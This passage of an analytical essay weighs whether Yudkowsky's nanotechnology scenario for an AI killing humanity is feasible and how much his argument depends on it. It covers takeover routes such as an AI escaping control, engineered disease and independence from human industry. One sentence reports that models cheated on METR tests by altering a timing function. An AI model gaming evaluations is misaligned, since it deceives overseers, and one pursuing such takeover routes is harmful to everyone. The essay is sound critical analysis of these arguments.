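Working out how many fingers someone is holding up is a poor comparison for the chemistry. No known law determines the number of fingers, but Schrödinger's equation determines whether a carbon pair will stay on a surface, so in principle that can be calculated instead of observed. The comparison works better for the dirt on a particular sample or a mistake in a published paper. The company's owner pointed out that many published results don't replicate, and that someone who can't repeat the experiments can't be sure which results to believe.

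Yudkowsky states this limit more exactly in the MIRI-hosted version of his list, where he notes that each bit of new information can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they seemed. A superintelligence could make far better use of each bit than people do, but it couldn't exceed that limit. dankrad's claim amounts to saying that existing data contain too few bits about nanomachines, though nobody in the debate had a way to count them.

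Secrecy may matter less than these arguments suggest. In item 3 of his list, Yudkowsky's first example of how an AI could become dangerous is one that its owners have explicitly authorized to build a nanosystem. Such an AI could use good laboratories openly and fail many times before it succeeded. Yudkowsky himself thought a million failures at nanotechnology would be too many for an AI, but unlike dankrad, he expected a sufficiently capable mind to need far fewer. Kokotajlo also said he had not been assuming secrecy, and that the AIs would get less done if they had to hide.

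dankrad expected the one-shot argument to hold for at least several more years, and listed the developments that might weaken it: factories that can make new machines without retooling, robots that can do laboratory work, more research on nanomachines, better biotechnology, and perhaps quantum computers.

### What had changed by late 2026

Simulation has improved. DeepMind released a functional learned by a neural network in 2021, but titotal reported that other researchers got no answer from it for about 30% of the metal compounds they tried. A colleague of titotal's doubted that learned functionals would ever be smooth enough to rely on. In *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe a much better one, Microsoft's Skala. They trained it on about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they computed with coupled-cluster methods,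 which require a lot of computation. On a standard collection of 55 sets of tests, its weighted average error was about 12 kilojoules per mole, against 13.5 for the best of the more computationally demanding functionals they compared. They found Skala slightly less smooth than traditional functionals, but still acceptably smooth.

Skala breaks the usual rule that greater accuracy requires more computing, at least for the lighter, non-metallic chemistry that diamond tool tips mostly involve. It is less accurate when bonds are breaking. Its largest error in any of the 55 test sets, about 53 kilojoules per mole, was on a set that reveals a well-known fault in how functionals treat stretched bonds. The molecules in that set are electrically charged and most tool tips aren't, so the error would not apply directly, but the weakness is still relevant because mechanosynthesis works by stretching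 bonds until the right one breaks.

Machine learning has also made simulations much faster. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 140 million density functional calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took 6.6 billion hours of processor-core time, an average of about 47 hours each. A neural network trained on them can estimate the forces between atoms in a small fraction of that time.

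Some of the data are close to what a designer of tool tips would want. The collection includes germanium and silicon atoms with organic groups attached, and the team generated many reactions by applying an imaginary force that pushed some atoms together and others apart until bonds changed. But it consists of molecules and clusters, not diamond surfaces, and the networks did worst on unfamiliar reactions, which matter most here. Their errors in the forces were five to seven times larger on these reactions than on new molecules in general. Their predictions also include any errors from the original functional. So an AI in 2026 could screen far more designs than titotal imagined in 2023, but it would still need experiments to learn which predictions to trust.

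Laboratories have changed less than computers have. titotal described an automated laboratory whose team claimed in 2023 to have made some 40 new materials, though other chemists later concluded that none was new. titotal credited the laboratory to Google, but it belonged to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which had used predictions from Google DeepMind. Several well-funded companies, including Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences, have since begun building automated laboratories. *the alphafold moment for materials is not any time soon* infers from their job advertisements that they still don't treat experimental data as the main bottleneck. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) attributes slow progress to the poor connection between AI models and experiments rather than to weak models.

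Biology was already further ahead before the dispute. In a 2018 TED talk, the biologist Dan Gibson described a prototype that received DNA code by email and turned it into DNA, proteins or viruses in a day or two, without human intervention. A machine like that could replace the person who mixes the proteins in Yudkowsky's first step, but the AI would still need another way to find out whether the resulting nanofactory worked.

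AI's own research ability has changed the most. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in March 2025 that the length of software tasks the models could finish about half the time had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within about a year. Speakers at the conference, by contrast, mentioned language models only in two passing jokes, and in the conference report, evidently written in 2025, titotal expected AI to remain a productivity tool for at least the next decade.

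*AI 2027* is only a scenario, and AI models have shown faults that would matter in a laboratory. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* cites tests by METR in which leading models cheated, for example by altering the timing function to fool the evaluation. But titotal's assumption that no intelligence explosion would occur within about a decade, a reasonable simplification in 2023, is now one of the main points in dispute. Kokotajlo's figure of a million superintelligences by 2030 no longer looks wild.

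Another premise no longer holds. When someone suggested that an AI might email a research group and ask for a few well-chosen measurements, the owner of the nanotechnology company replied that nobody was doing the relevant research or could easily start. The Ottawa team is now doing that research and publishing its results.

The premise that has changed least is that a person or robot has to do the experiments in real time. AI research is a poor guide to how much this matters, because most of its experiments run on computers, and more computers can run more of them. Placing carbon requires a microscope cooled to 4 kelvin and an image after every approach. If developing a nanofactory takes a few thousand such attempts, a handful of automated microscopes could make them in a year. If it takes billions, the AIs would have to build a new industry first. Neither Kokotajlo nor titotal had any way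 to estimate how many attempts it would take.

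## Whether the scenario was an example or a necessary premise

If the experiments took centuries, or the chemistry never worked at all, the damage to Yudkowsky's argument would depend on which of three possible roles the scenario played in it.

| Role | What the scenario does | If nobody could ever build the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | Helps people picture a general claim | The claim has as much support as before |
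| Lower bound | Supports the claim by describing one route that works | The claim loses that support, but other routes may exist |
| Premise | Supplies something the claim cannot do without | The claim fails |

### What the wording supports

A lower bound is a value that something cannot fall below. A weightlifter who has lifted 100 kilograms can lift at least that much. If the weights turn out to be hollow, the weightlifter may still be strong, but the lift no longer proves it. An example therefore has to be feasible to establish a lower bound, but it can illustrate an idea without being feasible, as a cartoon of someone lifting a bus illustrates strength.

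In item 2 of the list that MIRI hosts, Yudkowsky offers nanotechnology as evidence for his claim that an AI could easily gain overwhelming power without human infrastructure, so it matters whether the machines would work. Although he calls nanotechnology the "concrete example" he usually gives, he says he chose it because people had worked out "physically attainable lower bounds" for it, and that these are "sufficient to carry the point".

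Yudkowsky used the term "lower bound" for two things. One is what nanotechnology can physically do, which he took from other people's analysis. The other is his "lower-bound model" of how an AI would kill everyone, which also requires the AI to design the machines and get somebody to make the first ones. Even if the physics is right, an AI might be unable to do those things. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they write that early smarter-than-human AIs might not be able to build what physics allows.

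The same page has an example of how Drexler arrived at his bounds. He analysed computers made of sliding diamond rods because in 1992 they were easier to analyse than electronic ones, not because he thought they were the best possible. Four years later he and Merkle calculated that a less cautious design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, which suggests that the rod design underestimated what was possible. But a calculation is a reliable lower bound only if none of its important assumptions is too optimistic. If Muireall Prase was right that Drexler had assumed far too little friction, his analysis overestimated the rods' performance in that respect.

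Item 2 does not make nanotechnology a premise of Yudkowsky's whole case. In item 3 he lists several kinds of AI that would be dangerous enough to kill everyone if they went wrong, including one that could build something smarter than itself on computers it had hacked and one that could operate people as if they were machinery. Neither needs nanotechnology. However, nanotechnology is the only route to independence from human industry that item 2 describes. Without it, a reader would have to accept the claim on the general grounds that intelligence is powerful and the AI would have a great deal of it.

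Later in the list, Yudkowsky uses nanotechnology to illustrate how much power it would take to prevent a disaster. He thinks the builders of the first powerful AI will have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is using nanomachines to destroy all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He does not recommend this, and says it mildly overestimates the power required. Here the nanomachines are just an illustration, but if nobody could build them, humanity would also lose one of the few ways he describes to prevent the disaster.

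### Predicting the outcome without the method

The usual defence of the scenario is that a superintelligence would find methods nobody can name, so a mistake about one method is little evidence about the outcome. Kokotajlo gave the clearest version in reply to Jessica Wen, who expected engineering problems to make other AI threats very unlikely too. He said Yudkowsky's first guess about how to make nanotechnology was an amateur's, and that its failure was "very little evidence" about what a million superintelligences could do in a year. He pointed out that someone in the 19th century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight without being able to say how to build the aircraft.

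In the thread under *grey goo is unlikely*, one commenter argued that life had already covered the planet in grey goo, and compared bhauth's objections with old proofs that aircraft were impossible. People in the 19th century had seen birds, so they knew that something heavier than air could fly and only had to assume that engineers would find a way. Bacteria and algae similarly prove that tiny self-copying machines can exist. Somebody replied that bhauth had deliberately defined nanobots to exclude ordinary life. The first commenter accepted that but still thought life was relevant to whether something similar could exist. That seems right, though the evidence gets weaker the less the machine resembles a living thing.

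Kokotajlo also picked a prediction that came true. Engineers in the 1950s sketched nuclear-powered cars, and those never arrived.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the aircraft argument too. They write that the countless unworkable designs of the 17th century and earlier did not mean aeroplanes were impossible, only that a working design was hard to find. They apply this to an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed in 1998, a diamond or sapphire-like pressure vessel a thousandth of a millimetre across. Freitas calculated that such a vessel could withstand 100,000 atmospheres. Filled to only 1,000, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this design might not work, but deny that its failure would rule out every other replacement that carries hundreds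 of times more oxygen.

They are right about the logic, but the figure of 236 comes from Freitas's design. It would still hold if he had chosen the wrong pump, but not if nobody can make a flawless pressure vessel that small. In that case, "hundreds of times" would need some other justification. So a failed example can undermine part of the general claim, depending on which part of the example fails.

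bhauth had no patience with appeals to unknown methods. Imagining the question of what happens if a superintelligence finds something bhauth had missed, the post answers with more questions. What if it travels faster than light, or meets a friendly unicorn that grants it three wishes? bhauth argued that research and planning are possible only because seeing that something is conceivable differs from seeing how to do it. If someone slightly cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann could invent grey goo, bhauth added, "even I would at least be able to see how it would be done".

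The mockery is fair when aimed at people who use superintelligence to justify whatever they want to assume. But faster-than-light travel contradicts well-tested physics, and nobody has shown that a self-copying diamond machine does. Experts may also fail to see how to build something that a cleverer person could invent, because inventions often seem obvious only after someone has made them.

A commenter on titotal's investigation suggested that general physical limits could count against even routes that nobody has named. Such limits rule out an AI crashing the Moon into the Earth, whatever method it devises. For the diamondoid machines, the commenter imagined a proof that forming the bonds takes more energy than anything so small could store, so that only larger or externally powered devices would work. Nobody has produced such a proof, and the estimates of sunlight and carbon suggest that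 limited energy would slow the machines down without stopping them.

Neither of the main critics claimed to have made a general case against AI danger. In a side note to another post about AI risks, bhauth ruled out only grey goo and left open other ways for an AI to take over. titotal explicitly denied having offered a "conclusive debunking" of AI risk in general. titotal had investigated one method that Yudkowsky proposed, and expected people to have a very good chance of detecting and stopping anyone who tried it.

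So the defence is mostly a reply to a claim bhauth and titotal had not made. It works better against readers such as Torres, who dismissed the wider danger because the machines sounded absurd.

In 2013, leplen had already suspected in *For FAI* that people brought nanotechnology into discussions of AI as a "burdensome detail", to make the future sound more plausible. Adding details often makes a prediction easier to believe, but it also makes the prediction less likely to come true, because every detail has to be right. This is a fair criticism of anyone who predicts that an AI will kill people with nanomachines, but it doesn't apply to someone who predicts only that an AI could win and mentions nanomachines as one way.

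### The ship and its boilers

The sharpest argument among LessWrong commenters began when one wrote that nobody needs diamondoid technology to make tiny replicators that kill everything, because highly engineered bacteria could do it. Another commenter objected that when a mechanism someone has proposed many times turns out not to work, people should notice if they are keeping the conclusion by substituting a new mechanism, and should believe the conclusion at least somewhat less.

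In the objector's analogy, Alice says a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, and repeats this ten times. Bob, an expert on steel and heat, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice then says the ship will still sink, because it will hit a sandbar. The objector allowed that Alice could be right, but said her listeners should trust the prediction a little less, especially if she founded a group that warns people about the ship.

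The reply was that Alice's theory was sabotage, and an exploding boiler was just one possible answer to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. The objector countered that if Alice always said a lone saboteur would use the boilers, then learning that a lone saboteur couldn't do so would still be some evidence that the saboteur was less dangerous.

Someone then rewrote the story as "MacGyver Ruin", a 43-point parody of Yudkowsky's list. MacGyver is the hero of an American television series who escapes from trouble by improvising gadgets. In point 2, Alice says MacGyver will not find it difficult to overpower the crew, and gives exploding boilers as her concrete example and lower bound. Bob publishes a 24-minute reply, mostly about ordinary saboteurs, who would have trouble getting past the second guard. He says little about MacGyver because that would mean guessing about two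 speculative things at once.

The parodist said that Bob's reply would make an explosion seem less likely but would not "measurably" change the chance of the ship sinking. The boilers were only an example, and an opponent with many methods available does not depend on any one of them.

The objector asked whether "measurably" meant not at all or not much. They argued that if people who fear MacGyver listed their ten clearest ways for him to sink the ship and none worked, everyone should lower their estimate of the danger, so the failure of one should lower it by a smaller amount. The objector also imagined a world in which nobody had ever offered a concrete example, only assurances that MacGyver improvises very well. Most people would be less worried in that world, so losing one example should make them slightly less worried.

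One commenter drew a comparison with chess, where a beginner can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing which moves the champion will play. The commenter then imagined someone who claims that MacGyver can win from a certain position, tries to prove it by playing the position themselves, and loses. The loss would be very weak evidence about MacGyver, which is Kokotajlo's point about amateurs again. But champions have a long record of beating beginners under fixed rules, whereas no superintelligence has a record of beating humanity.

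The parodist finally explained that they meant "measurably" literally. If their estimate of ruin was 56.4% before they read Bob, it was still 56.4% afterwards, and they thought only a change of at least 0.1 percentage points would count. They asked how large a change the objector had in mind, but nobody offered a number.

The effect of titotal's investigation depends on how likely the AI's other routes are to work, which may explain why the two could not agree. Suppose the investigation lowers someone's estimate of the chance that nanotechnology would work for the AI from 30% to 20%, and that the other routes are independent of it. If this person gives the other routes a combined 70% chance, the chance that at least one route works falls from 79% to 76%. If they give the other routes 99%, it falls from 99.3% to 99.2%, which is about the smallest change the parodist would count.

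The objector was right that the change is not zero, but it can be tiny, as the parodist said. Their real disagreement was about how strong the case is without nanotechnology, which the story about the ship could not settle. The routes may not be independent either. If nanotechnology failed because experiments are slow and nature is hard to predict, the same problems would hamper other inventions the AI might try. Yudkowsky also chose this example because experts had already analysed its feasibility, so its failure would be a reason to trust his other judgements about feasibility slightly less.

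The ship story is unfair to Yudkowsky in one respect, because Bob showed that the boilers could not explode, while titotal showed only that nobody was close to building the machines.

### Dying without warning

Another commenter on titotal's investigation made the narrower claim that nanotechnology is "load bearing" in the version of the story where an AI kills everyone without warning or visible preparation. The commenter thought this version was unlikely unless an AI could build self-copying nanofactories without a long series of slow, expensive experiments. Such factories would let it quickly make itself more computing hardware without relying on global supply chains. The commenter added that human civilization might still be vulnerable in other ways.

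A sceptic about nanotechnology, who expected an AI to prefer conventional biotechnology, answered that Yudkowsky often says his argument does not depend on nanotechnology, and that this seemed "obviously true". The sceptic guessed that Yudkowsky's interest in the subject came from what he had read when he was young.

That denial doesn't address speed, since an AI might be able to defeat humanity without nanotechnology but not overnight. An AI that kills its chip makers and power engineers soon loses its chips and power, as dankrad pointed out, unless it has already replaced those workers. Replacing them with robots and ordinary factories would presumably take years and be hard to hide. Item 2 is also about becoming independent of human infrastructure, so the narrower claim comes very close to what Yudkowsky was using nanotechnology to prove.

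Many people who worry about AI don't rely on the sudden version. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022) that the danger does not depend on superintelligence, because AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would have the advantage if they acted together. He reasoned that the computers used to train the first such AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. His argument uses nanotechnology neither as a premise nor as a lower bound. But the danger he describes is slower, because people would know they were running hundreds of millions of AIs, even if they did not know what the AIs were planning.

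A commenter on titotal's post similarly considered Yudkowsky's nanotechnology arguments mostly unimportant, because weaker AIs will have made humanity obsolete before anyone builds an extremely powerful one. The commenter thought the arguments were still useful for answering people who think even an arbitrarily clever AI could do little unless someone gave it nuclear weapons, since nanotechnology is one of several reasons to doubt that.

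### Engineered microbes instead

The argument about the ship began with the suggestion that engineered bacteria could replace the diamond machines. The idea is appealing because bacteria already exist, copy themselves and don't require anyone to build diamond. Several other participants also found biology the more plausible danger. bhauth, for example, dismissed grey goo but considered artificial pathogens a major concern.

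One commenter called this "the more interesting and important claim to check". The commenter agreed that the barriers to engineering bacteria are much lower, but said that people might detect the microbes and respond, and that a biological timer or trigger might not be reliable enough. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the machines strike everyone at the same moment. Microbes vary and mutate, so some would probably act before the signal, and the early cases would warn people.

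The commenter did mention one case in which microbes changed the whole planet. More than two billion years ago, bacteria released oxygen into the air, which poisoned much of the life of the time. The commenter wondered how long that took and whether intelligent creatures could have stopped it. It took many millions of years, so they would have had a long time to try.

The person who had proposed bacteria declined to explain which kind could be dangerous, calling that information a serious "infohazard", meaning it could cause harm if it spread. Somebody replied that they knew a way to stop any engineered bacteria but wouldn't reveal it, for the same reason.

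The joke makes a fair point, since nobody can check a secret argument. The commenter who had asked about detection added that secrecy weakens the public case and keeps sceptics out, so the people still working on the question may be more credulous. The commenter sensibly proposed that a sceptic trusted by both sides could review the argument privately, perhaps under a non-disclosure agreement. Without something like this, an outsider can reasonably believe that engineered microbes are dangerous, as many biologists do, but cannot judge whether they could kill everyone.

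Microbes are also only a partial substitute for diamondoid bacteria. A disease might kill people, which makes that part of the scenario easier to believe, but the AI would still depend on human industry and its supply chains.

### The version in the 2025 book

The second part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, is a story about how an AI might cause human extinction. In SuperSummary's retelling, a company called Galvanic finishes training a reasoning model named Sable in the near future. Sable escapes its owners' control and secretly builds up its power. An engineered disease then kills many people and leaves the survivors dependent on AI labour, and Sable becomes superintelligent only later. Diamondoid bacteria play no part in the takeover.

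The supplement says the story does not assume Sable has any general ability to build things atom by atom. Another page, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, says the authors deliberately chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, and could plausibly have let Sable reach superintelligence almost at once. The story also deals with the supply chain problem, because people keep the infrastructure running while the AI prepares to do without them.

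Yudkowsky and Soares present the story as an illustration. In *Resources for Part II*, they write that it "isn't a prediction" and warn readers not to fixate too much on one narrative. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say that Sable has many options and that the story arbitrarily follows one of them. They intend the arguments in the first part of the book to make their case. The book answers people who accuse them of imagining impossible science-fiction technology, according to the list of topics in *Resources for Chapter 6*, but the detailed discussion of nanotechnology appears only online.

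There, Yudkowsky and Soares still consider nanotechnology likely. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could work it out mostly by thinking, without very long testing. They still describe self-copying machines that live on sunlight and air, and still compare the forces that fold proteins to static cling, though they now mention in a footnote proteins' covalently linked backbones and the sulfur bonds in hair and nails. But they write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument we make in the book", because humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if no technology let it win immediately.

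In 2022 Yudkowsky offered nanotechnology as a lower bound that was enough to make his point, and in late 2023 he still argued that the possibility of machines stronger than biology "sets a lower bound" on how an AI could kill people. By 2025 he and Soares treated such machines as an extra advantage that the AI would probably have. His argument had come to depend less on the machines, though he had not become noticeably more doubtful about them.

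The supplement also uses a lower bound that is easier to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares now treat living things as the minimum that technology could achieve. They start from algae, which are microscopic, run on sunlight and copy themselves in less than a day. Algae indisputably do these things, but people have always lived alongside them, so the example shows much less than diamondoid bacteria were meant to show. To get from algae to a weapon, a reader still has to accept that an AI could improve enormously on algae.

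In a footnote, the authors give less weight to another source they rely on, Freitas's study of how fast replicators could consume the living world. They say it gives neither a clear upper bound nor a clear lower one, because some of his assumptions were too cautious and others were not. They call it a "middling estimate" and suggest the true minimum might be three hours or thirty days but is almost surely not three years.

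Much of the discussion of the book has been about the AI rather than its weapons. The video channel AI in Context retold the Sable story without Sable's human-like long-term memory or its ability to think better by running on more machines at once. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the AI in Context retelling* gives the reason that more capable versions of existing AI might be dangerous enough without such breakthroughs. Jakub Kraus opened a review for Lawfare, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), with Yudkowsky's April 2022 announcement that humanity was not going to solve the problem of aligning AI with human aims. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes an essay by Carlsmith on how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe, and "Unfalsifiable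 stories of doom" by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu.

That last title names a risk in treating every scenario as only an example. If a scenario's failure never counts against the conclusion, chemistry and engineering can't test that conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares answer doubters by inviting them to write an equally detailed story in which everything goes well. In their experience, such stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The exercise is useful, but it requires doubters to give a complete account of the future while excusing Yudkowsky and Soares from defending the details of their own.
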